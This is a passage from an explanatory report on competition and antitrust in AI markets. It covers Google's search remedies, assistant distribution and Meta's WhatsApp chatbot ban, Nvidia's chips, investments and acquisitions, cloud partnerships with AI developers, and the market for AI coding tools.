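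Google must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of part of its search index and some of its data on users' searches and clicks. It must supply them with search results and advertisements for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries, and the limit then falls to encourage competitors to build their own systems.

The government filed the case in 2020, before most people had heard of chatbots, but generative AI changed the remedies in two ways. First, the ban on exclusive deals covers Google's Gemini assistant, because the judge feared that Google would use the same methods again. According to testimony at the remedies hearing, Google began paying Samsung in January 2025 to install Gemini on its phones. Second, AI companies that plan to compete with Google in search can qualify for the search data and results. This could matter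 a great deal to OpenAI, which asked Google for access to its search results in 2024 and was refused.

Generative AI also made the judge more lenient. He accepted that if Google kept paying, partners would have a reason to stay with it, because it can pay more than anyone else. But he thought that banning the payments might hurt phone and browser makers, and that AI companies were in a better financial position to compete than older search engines had been. The government argues in its appeal that AI should have made him stricter, because it offers a rare chance for competition in search and Google can use its monopoly profits to end that chance.

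Others think the remedies go too far. In its brief to the appeals court, summarized in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects that they extend to AI markets the trial never examined. That is true, but a remedy limited to older search engines would leave Google free to buy the placements that are likely to matter most.

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026 and last six years. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that Google had still shared no data by May because a technical committee had yet to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the criteria for who counts as a competitor. In the autumn the two sides were still arguing in court about how to carry out the remedies.

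Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole judgment overturned, while the government wants a ban on payments but no longer seeks the sale of Chrome. They jointly asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027.

In September 2026 another judge refused to break up Google's advertising-technology business, which she had found to be an illegal monopoly. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that both judges left Google with the tools it had used to monopolize. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. His criticism is stronger for the payments than for the data, because nobody has had a chance to use the data yet.

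### Assistants inside older products

Google has put Gemini almost everywhere it has users. Gemini writes summaries above search results, and more than two billion people a month were seeing these summaries by mid-2025. It has also been replacing the older Google Assistant on Android phones. In January 2025 Google stopped charging businesses $20 or more per user for Gemini in Workspace, its office suite, and included it in the suite while raising the price of a typical plan from $12 to $14.

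Large businesses at first had to pay $30 a month per user to add Copilot to their Microsoft office programs, but in January 2025 Microsoft added it to home subscriptions and raised the American price by $3 a month. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft that October, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them clearly that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot.

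Apple has no leading model of its own. In January 2026 it announced a multi-year agreement with Google to base its next models, including those behind its voice assistant Siri, on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Google pays Apple far more than that to be the default search engine, because it gets the users, their queries and the advertising revenue. With Siri, Google supplies a component, while Apple keeps its own brand on the assistant and runs the models on its own devices and servers. The agreement is a commercial success for Google, but it doesn't make Gemini the default assistant on the iPhone in the way that Google is the default search engine.

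### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. At the time, people could also use WhatsApp to chat with rival assistants such as ChatGPT. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms that banned these rivals from WhatsApp starting 15 January 2026.

Italy's competition authority, which had been investigating the addition of Meta AI to WhatsApp since July 2025, acted first. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy. Meta let rivals stay on WhatsApp there but began charging them roughly 6 euro cents per message. At that price, a customer who gets ten replies a day costs the provider about €18 a month, close to the price of many AI subscriptions.

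The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta offered rivals access for a fee, and in May it offered them a free month. Neither offer satisfied the Commission, which regarded the fee as equivalent to a ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order can last until June 2029. According to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*, the Commission had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

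The Commission provisionally considers that Meta has dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. Its full decision also rejected the company's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their messages put too much strain on Meta's systems (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

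Meta's argument has some merit in OpenAI's case. About 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, while more than 800 million were using ChatGPT every week by the autumn of 2025. The ban was much more serious for a small company such as Luzia, a Spanish developer whose assistant started on WhatsApp. The Commission acted less than five months after the ban took effect, whereas Microsoft's promises on Teams came more than six years after the tie began. Because the Commission acted so early, there was little evidence yet of how the ban would affect the market.

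### Whether distribution decides the outcome

Distribution alone does not decide which assistants are most popular. Estimates by the research company Sensor Tower for June 2026, as given in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), suggest that the leading assistants do not all come from Google, Microsoft and Meta, despite those companies' advantage in distribution.

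| Assistant | Older products that carry it | Users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | None of OpenAI's own | 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | Search, Android, Chrome, Workspace | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None of Anthropic's own | 245 million | 10.3% |

Every other company had less than 5%. The shares match each assistant's users divided by the sum of all assistants' users, so someone who uses two assistants counts twice.

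ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within roughly two months of its release in November 2022, through a website that people had to find for themselves. It already had hundreds of millions of users when Apple began letting Siri users send it questions in December 2024. Claude is an even better counterexample in one respect, because it came after ChatGPT and lacked the advantage of being first.

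Copilot had one of the best starting positions in business software. In January 2026 Microsoft said it had sold businesses 15 million Copilot subscriptions, equal to about 3% of their more than 450 million subscriptions to its office suites. But these customers had to pay a lot extra for Copilot, so its slow start is weak evidence of what would happen if Microsoft included it at no charge, as it did with Teams. The free version is a better test, and it did not become one of the leading assistants even though Microsoft put it into Windows and its Edge browser.

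Meta said in May 2025 that a billion people a month were using Meta AI. Nearly all of them must have done so inside WhatsApp, Instagram or Facebook, where tapping a search bar can open the assistant. Estimates of app and website use miss most of this activity, so they understate Meta AI's reach, but Meta's figure counts someone who tapped once the same as someone who relies on the assistant every day. Elon Musk's xAI has a similar advantage because it offers its Grok assistant to users of the social network X. Grok's growth has largely stalled, however, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

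Gemini is the best evidence for the power of distribution, which probably helped Google win users quickly for its better products but had not done much for the weaker ones. ChatGPT had more than half of the market until January 2026, and Gemini took much of what it lost. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) also describes consumers as increasingly choosing Gemini. Google had been promoting Gemini on Android phones since 2024, but the number of users grew fastest after it released a popular image editor in August 2025 and a much stronger model that November. Comparing Gemini's growth on Android phones and on iPhones would help to separate the effect of distribution from that of better products, because Google controls the defaults only on Android.

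The choice of measure makes a big difference. ChatGPT had more than 81% of visits to six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). It had about 61 billion visits, compared with fewer than 15 billion for the other five combined. That is roughly 56 visits for each of the 1.1 billion users in Sensor Tower's estimate. The visit and user figures come from different companies and months, but they suggest that many people have tried a second assistant while doing most of their work in ChatGPT.

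Defaults seem to matter less for assistants than they did for search. Most people can't tell two search engines apart on an ordinary query, so they have no reason to change the setting. Early chatbots differed in obvious ways, and trying another took a minute and was often free. As the leading assistants become more alike, people may care less which one they use, and defaults could matter more.

Access to files and phone functions may also matter more as assistants start doing tasks for people. An assistant that books a trip needs the user's email, calendar and payment details, and the company that makes the phone or office software can give its own assistant better access to them than it gives rival assistants. That company does not need to have the best model. Copilot has run mainly on OpenAI's models and, since September 2025, partly on Anthropic's, so Microsoft can gain users even when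 another company built the model.

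## From chips and cloud computing to AI models

Chip and cloud companies have extended their strong position in computing power towards AI models. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has expanded into software, networking, finance and the distribution of models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and have bought stakes in the developers that use it. Google also trains its own leading models.

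### Who holds the compute

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Google's share at a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million of the H100 chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad. Epoch AI bases its estimates on sales figures, company accounts and analysts' reports, and converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many calculations each can do per second.

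Companies often train AI models on chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Where the compute came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
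| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest goes to selecting advertisements and videos, answering search queries or serving smaller customers. The estimated ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used more.

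Nvidia's share of the chip market depends on what one counts. Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026), a Bloomberg article from August, puts it at roughly 90% of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand* reports estimates from about 70% to 86%, including one of about 81% for 2026 from the market research firm IDC. The 90% figure is plausible as a share of the chips that companies sell to others, but not of all computing power, because Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google's own chips provide about a fifth of the world total.

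On any of these measures, Nvidia is well above the level at which the European Commission normally presumes dominance. Its prices also suggest market power. Nvidia reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) of 74.8% for the three months to October 2026. Bloomberg reports that this is about 20 percentage points higher than the margins of Nvidia's nearest rivals, and that some of Nvidia's largest customers have been told to expect server prices to rise by more than 15%.

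No cloud company has a comparable share. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined 61% was almost the same as a year earlier, but Amazon had lost three percentage points and Google had gained three. These figures cover all cloud services, including storage and web hosting, so they are only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips.

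### CUDA and complete systems

In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its chips for general calculations. It includes programming tools and large libraries of fast, well-tested routines. Nvidia gives CUDA away but designed it to run only on its own chips. An engineer who has spent months tuning a program for CUDA has to rewrite and retest parts of it before it will run well on a chip from AMD or Google. The licence also forbids decompiling CUDA programs to run them on other companies' chips.

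Nvidia earns its money from chips, so CUDA mostly protects that market. CUDA also makes Nvidia's newer products easier to sell, because an engineer who already knows it can use Nvidia's software for robots or drug discovery without learning another system.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) provides some evidence of how widely AI researchers use Nvidia's chips. It counts how often AI research papers name the chips they used. Based on the first five months of 2026, it projects that Nvidia's chips will account for 44,715 of 49,339 mentions that year, or about 91%. But the largest developers publish little about their hardware, so the count mainly covers universities and smaller companies.

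Those users also find it hardest to switch chips. Most researchers write models in frameworks such as PyTorch, which work on several kinds of chip, so only the routines that most affect speed have to be written for each one. A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on compute can hire a team to do this. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A university laboratory with two engineers will probably stay with the chips it already uses. Coding models may reduce this difference by making the routines cheaper to rewrite.

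Networking is a more ordinary case of selling a second product. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of fast networking equipment, for about $7 billion in 2020. China's competition regulator approved the purchase on the condition that Nvidia not force Chinese customers to buy the chips and the networking equipment together. In September 2025, the regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia violated the country's antitrust law. Nvidia said it complied with the law.

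Nvidia now sells complete racks as well as separate parts. Its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 AI chips so closely that software can use them almost like one large chip. The rack also contains Nvidia's own general-purpose processors, which data centres used to buy mostly from Intel and AMD. The customer gets a faster system because the same engineers designed all the parts, but can no longer choose the best switch or processor from another company. A rival that makes only one part therefore cannot sell to that customer. Nvidia has partly addressed this problem since 2025 by letting other companies connect their own processors to its networking technology.

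Nvidia has replied to all such complaints that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. This is partly true because its chips are good, which would also make it hard to measure how much CUDA or the racks add to its market share.

### Investing in customers

Nvidia also finances companies that buy its chips. Many of them are "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia owns shares in the best-known one, CoreWeave, and promised in September 2025 that until 2032 it would pay for any computing capacity CoreWeave did not sell to other customers, up to an initial $6.3 billion. This makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow money for more chips. Nvidia has invested in AI developers too. In the same month, it said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, but it later settled on a smaller investment.

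Nvidia's high margin makes such deals cheap only if nobody else would have bought the products. Suppose Nvidia buys $100 million of new shares in a cloud company, which spends all the money on Nvidia's products. At a gross margin of about 75%, those products cost Nvidia about $25 million to make. Nvidia gets its $100 million back as revenue, so if it had no other buyer for the products, it has acquired the shares for about $25 million. When chips are scarce, another customer would have paid $100 million for the products, so the shares cost Nvidia the full $100 million.

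Chips have been scarce for most of the AI boom, so Nvidia probably has another reason. Its largest customers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are designing their own chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, which gives them considerable bargaining power. Neoclouds have no chips of their own to promote. The consultancy Kearney describes CoreWeave as a channel for Nvidia outside the largest cloud companies, and calculates that CoreWeave received more than 5% of Nvidia's supply while earning only about 2% of global cloud revenue.

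Nvidia's latest results are consistent with this. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to the largest cloud companies in the three months to October 2026. Its data-centre sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses almost tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion, raising these customers' share of data-centre revenue from about 31% to 44%. The filing doesn't separate the companies Nvidia had financed from those that paid with their own money.

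Competition could suffer if a cloud company buys only Nvidia's chips to keep Nvidia happy as an investor, or to avoid a longer wait for its next delivery. Nvidia has said that its investments don't affect how it supplies customers. The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The investigation covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. France is also investigating Nvidia. As of that report, in late October, neither country had publicly accused Nvidia of breaking the law.

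LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's financing of neoclouds in particular could expose it to an antitrust suit. Nvidia reportedly paused such deals that month.

The deals also carry financial risk. In the late 1990s the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to new telephone companies, and lost both the loans and the customers when those companies failed. Nvidia is much more profitable than they were, but investors have become nervous. Its shares fell by about 40% in a month, according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, is examining its accounts. The inquiry is in its early stages, and it isn't clear which accounting practices it concerns, according to *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid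 deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

### Groq and Hugging Face

Groq designed chips for inference, or running a finished model to answer requests. Challengers to Nvidia have a better chance in inference than in training, because a chip can be simpler if it only has to run certain kinds of model quickly. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Investors had valued the whole company at $6.9 billion three months earlier.

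Nvidia may have thought the technology was worth that much to a company that could build it into millions of systems. It may also have been willing to pay extra to weaken a competitor. The price fits both explanations. If the second is right, the deal protected Nvidia's core market and had little to do with entering a new one.

A company has to report a large merger to the authorities, who can try to block it. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology instead of buying the company, and the licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still license the technology to others. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information to find out whether it chose this structure to avoid a review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Nvidia answered that the deal showed the American system promoting innovation and rewarding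 entrepreneurs. Stanciuc points out that this defends the result but doesn't explain the structure. She also thinks the government would have a hard case, because it would have to show that the deal worked like a merger even though control of Groq never formally changed hands. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the deal, since it could hardly order Groq's former engineers to go back.

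Hugging Face is further from Nvidia's core market. Developers use Hugging Face's website to share open-weight models and datasets, and its free software to run them. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.9 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Stan reports that the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open.

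That promise is easy to believe in one respect. People who download open-weight models need chips to run them, so Nvidia benefits when there are many good models and they are easy to find. This follows the one-monopoly-profit argument. It would also be hard to restrict access to the models, since anyone who has downloaded one can usually put a copy on another website.

The risk is greater for rival chipmakers, because Hugging Face maintains software that helps its models run on chips from AMD, Google and Amazon. All three companies invested in Hugging Face in 2023. Under Nvidia's ownership, this software could get fewer engineers or receive updates a few months late. If a new model worked immediately on Nvidia's chips but awkwardly on AMD's, developers would have another reason to buy from Nvidia. A promise to keep the platform "open" might not cover this, because every model would still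 be on the website. A more useful promise would specify how soon Hugging Face must support other companies' chips.

Nvidia also makes open-weight models. Stan reports that Nvidia is in talks about taking over Reflection AI, another developer of such models, or increasing its investment in the company. If Nvidia owned the website as well, it could recommend its own models first, much as Google promoted its own shopping service in search results.

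### Cloud companies as investors

The large cloud companies could have kept their chips for their own models. All of them train models, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the laboratories inside Google and Meta as much more advanced than those at Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon owned enough chips to compete with any developer, so a lack of compute evidently did not hold them back. They invested in companies that had better researchers and models.

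In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The agency had used its legal powers to demand information from all five companies. The terms varied, but the cloud companies received shares or similar rights in the developers, part of the developers' revenue, and access to some of their technology. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

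The Microsoft partnership is the oldest, and both companies have published its main terms. The table combines these with press reports.

| What changes hands | Who provides it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Microsoft | $1 billion in 2019, and about $13 billion promised in total by 2025 |
| Cloud spending | OpenAI | A commitment in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of services |
| Part of OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI | Reportedly 20%, payable until 2030 up to a fixed total |
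| Part of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models | Microsoft | 20% until April 2026, nothing since |
| Use of OpenAI's models and technology | OpenAI | A licence until 2032, no longer exclusive since April 2026 |

The first two rows partly cancel out. Suppose Microsoft invests $10 billion, and OpenAI spends all of it on Microsoft's cloud. If providing that computing costs Microsoft $6 billion, Microsoft gets $10 billion of OpenAI shares for $6 billion. As with Nvidia's investments, the saving disappears if another customer would have rented the same chips. OpenAI gets compute that it could not yet pay for from its own sales.

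When someone buys a ChatGPT subscription, Microsoft receives part of the price, as well as some of what OpenAI pays for the computing power to answer the subscriber's questions. Microsoft therefore makes money even when people choose ChatGPT over its own Copilot. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI's shares in October 2025, which gives it less reason to harm OpenAI than a cloud company with no stake would have, though it may favor OpenAI over other developers.

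According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI used to receive only 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, which was probably much less profitable for OpenAI than selling access itself. OpenAI gave up this share in the April 2026 renegotiation in exchange for the freedom to sell its products through any cloud company.

The Federal Trade Commission's staff had three main concerns about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. They could make it expensive for a developer to leave its partner. They could also give the cloud company confidential details about the developer's technology and business that rival cloud companies would not have. The staff's report did not conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

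### How well the partnerships have held

The second concern has proved less serious for the largest developers than it looked in 2023. OpenAI at first had to rent all its computing power from Microsoft. By 2025 it wanted more than Microsoft was prepared to build. That January, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in return for the right to match other companies' offers, and in October it gave up that right too. OpenAI has signed large contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of services from Amazon.

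Anthropic never depended on a single company to the same extent. Amazon had invested $8 billion in it by the end of 2024, and Google about $3 billion by early 2025. In October 2025, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of Google's own chips. A month later, Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic has also rented computing power from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it.

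Google has the clearest motive to hold a competitor back, because it owns one of the best AI labs. Epoch AI's central estimates suggest that Google DeepMind used only about a third of Google's compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to advertising, search and outside customers, including Anthropic. Google could have kept more for itself, but it supplied Anthropic, a direct rival, with an enormous number of chips. It earns rent from doing so and shares in Anthropic's success. It also knew that Anthropic could have gone to Amazon.

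This evidence comes from the two developers with the most bargaining power. A start-up that needs 500 chips for three months can't use an offer from Google to get better terms from Microsoft, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows how often they make such customers wait while they serve a larger partner. This makes the agency's first concern harder to dismiss.

Companies may also compete less hard when they own parts of their rivals. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in OpenAI. A company that earns money from a rival's success loses less when a customer switches to that rival. The railroad that shared its owners with a coal mine had a similar reason to favor the mine. But most of these stakes are small compared with the investors' other businesses, and Google's stake in Anthropic carried no voting rights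 as of 2025, according to court documents.

### Paying for data centres

The large technology companies pay for much of this with money from their older businesses. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Some of this spending is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery vans.

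For comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's budget is more than four times that. But OpenAI rents its compute, so part of the $740 billion pays for data centres that OpenAI will use. A cloud company can recover its money without successful AI models of its own if its customers' models succeed.

Profits from advertising and shopping no longer cover all of the companies' spending. Alphabet's businesses brought in about $165 billion of cash in 2025, more than enough for that year's building work but not for the 2026 plan. The Next Web reported that by October 2026, spending on building had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more cash than their operations produced. They can borrow or use their savings for a while, but they can't keep increasing their spending at this rate for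 many years unless AI products start to earn far more.

Start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic have instead raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Tangermann reports that American share prices fell sharply two days later as investors worried whether spending on AI would pay off. A core business with steady profits is most valuable at such times. If investors stop funding AI, Google can still draw on its profits from search advertising, while a developer without such a business has to cut its orders for compute or accept a richer partner's terms.

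Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion within three months, secwatch.observer reports. Its products cost about $29 billion to make in those three months, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate. They reserve scarce memory and factory capacity, much of it at the chip manufacturer TSMC. A Bloomberg analyst argued in August, when the commitments were smaller, that Nvidia's buying power makes it harder for smaller chip companies to get enough capacity. This is input foreclosure, whether or not Nvidia intends it. But if demand falls, Nvidia will have promised to pay for parts it can't sell.

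### Other chips and newer chips

Nvidia's biggest customers have become its most serious competitors. Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for more than a decade. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in computing power to TPUs, since Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have relied mostly on Nvidia. Google has begun letting customers use TPUs outside its own data centres, so it now competes more directly with Nvidia. Amazon says its chip business would have annual revenue of more than $25 billion if it were a separate company.

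Other chip companies are growing too, though from a much lower level.

- AMD, the second-largest maker of the type of chip that Nvidia sells, had $6.7 billion of data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia's total revenue in nearly the same three months was $96.2 billion.
- Broadcom, which helps Google, Meta and others design chips, expects to sell $56 billion of AI chips this year.
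- OpenAI has designed an inference chip with Broadcom and plans to start using it by the end of 2026. It will continue to train its models on Nvidia's chips.
- About 150 companies are working on AI chips, according to Jon Peddie Research. One of them, Cerebras, has sold shares to the public and signed deals with OpenAI and Amazon.

Bloomberg's article also shows that Amazon and Meta still depend heavily on Nvidia. Amazon sends it about a quarter of its capital spending, which would be about $55 billion this year, and Meta has recently increased its spending on Nvidia despite planning several chips of its own. One reason is that Nvidia now introduces a new design every year. A new chip can take several years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a challenger has to design its chip to compete with one that Nvidia hasn't announced yet. Most challengers also depend on TSMC.

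Google's and Amazon's chips limit Nvidia's power, but they don't necessarily make the market for AI models more competitive. Google gets its computing power without paying Nvidia's margin, while a developer that rents Nvidia's chips from a cloud company pays both companies' margins. If Google's TPUs replaced half of Nvidia's sales, the chip market would be less concentrated, but Google would be stronger at every stage from chips to applications. The effect on developers depends on whether Google keeps selling TPUs to its rivals on reasonable terms, as it does to Anthropic.

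Chips become obsolete quickly, which gives challengers another opening. In 2023, every developer wanted Nvidia's H100. By January 2026, it brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of that revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Customers therefore choose chips again every year or two, and those willing to rewrite some software can switch suppliers.

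A lead in compute also shrinks quickly because developers are buying so much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If it had bought none in 2025, it would have finished the year with less than a quarter of that total, behind the other four developers in the table.

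## AI companies entering coding, law, finance and research

Developers use this computing power to train models that can work in many fields. A model that can fix software can also review a lease or summarise a medical study, so its developer can enter all of these fields cheaply. The developer usually also sells the model to companies already in those fields, so it ends up competing with its own customers.

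### One training bill for many fields

As a hypothetical example, if training a model costs 1,000 and adapting it to one field costs 20, a developer can enter ten fields for 1,200. Ten specialist companies that each trained and adapted their own model would spend 10,200 in total.

Specialists rarely train a large model. They rent one through an API, paying 20 to adapt it and then a fee for each use. If the developer spends 1 to run a task and charges 3, each task costs the specialist 2 more than it costs the developer. This disadvantage is much smaller than if the specialist had to train its own model.

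Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that in 2026 companies were spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models and businesses $176.8 billion a year on using AI, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026).

The additions for each field are cheap by comparison. They include examples of good work, connections to the databases that professionals use, and a sales team. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models to do financial work. If 100 of them worked 1,000 hours each, their pay would total $15 million.

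A developer also sees what its customers use the model for. These records show which kinds of work are growing and which customers pay for them, and may also be useful for training. Amazon has similar information about the independent sellers on its website, and in 2022 it promised the European Commission not to use their private data in its own retail business. In February 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of conversations with Claude, about 37% of which involved software or mathematical work. It released its own coding tool the same month, but AI's popularity with programmers was already clear without usage data.

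### Coding

Cursor and Windsurf built code editors around models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Anthropic then released Claude Code, an agent that can work through a whole programming task, and OpenAI followed with Codex in spring 2025. Both companies kept selling their models to independent toolmakers.

Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. By August, Claude Code's growth had slowed to about 5% over four weeks, compared with 21% for OpenAI's Codex, which had reached 20 million weekly users. The Codex figure may include people who use OpenAI's related agent for office work.

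Rojas (2026), *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, gives Menlo Ventures' estimates for the whole market. The 2025 figures for the independents and the total are calculated from its growth rates.

| Business spending on AI coding tools | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | About $1 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Independent companies | About $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
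| Total | About $4.4 billion | $34.0 billion |

The independents' share fell from almost four-fifths to 30% in one year, yet their revenue nearly tripled. The model makers won a large share of the second market but have not excluded the independents. The independents' position is somewhat weaker than it appears in the table, because they pay part of their revenue to the model makers as API fees.

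Surveys disagree about which model maker leads. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. An earlier survey by another venture capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, found that 78% of large companies used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, so each found its own company ahead, though the surveys also measured different things. In a third survey, of 162 companies, 33% named OpenAI's platform as the main one on which they build agents, 24% named Google's and 11% named Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

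The a16z figures of 78% and 44% add up to 122%, so at least 22% of those companies must have used both suppliers.

### Windsurf and Cursor lose access

In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. Techzine reports that when Anthropic launched Claude 4 that May, it gave Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot direct access but not Windsurf, whose users had to access it in a more expensive and awkward way. In June, Anthropic also cut most of Windsurf's access to older Claude models.

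Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf. He said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf responded by offering its users Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*.

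OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and paid a large fee to license its technology. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* compares this arrangement to other deals between AI companies and start-ups that avoid the risk of a merger review. Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of Windsurf, which regained access to Claude once OpenAI no longer seemed likely to own it.

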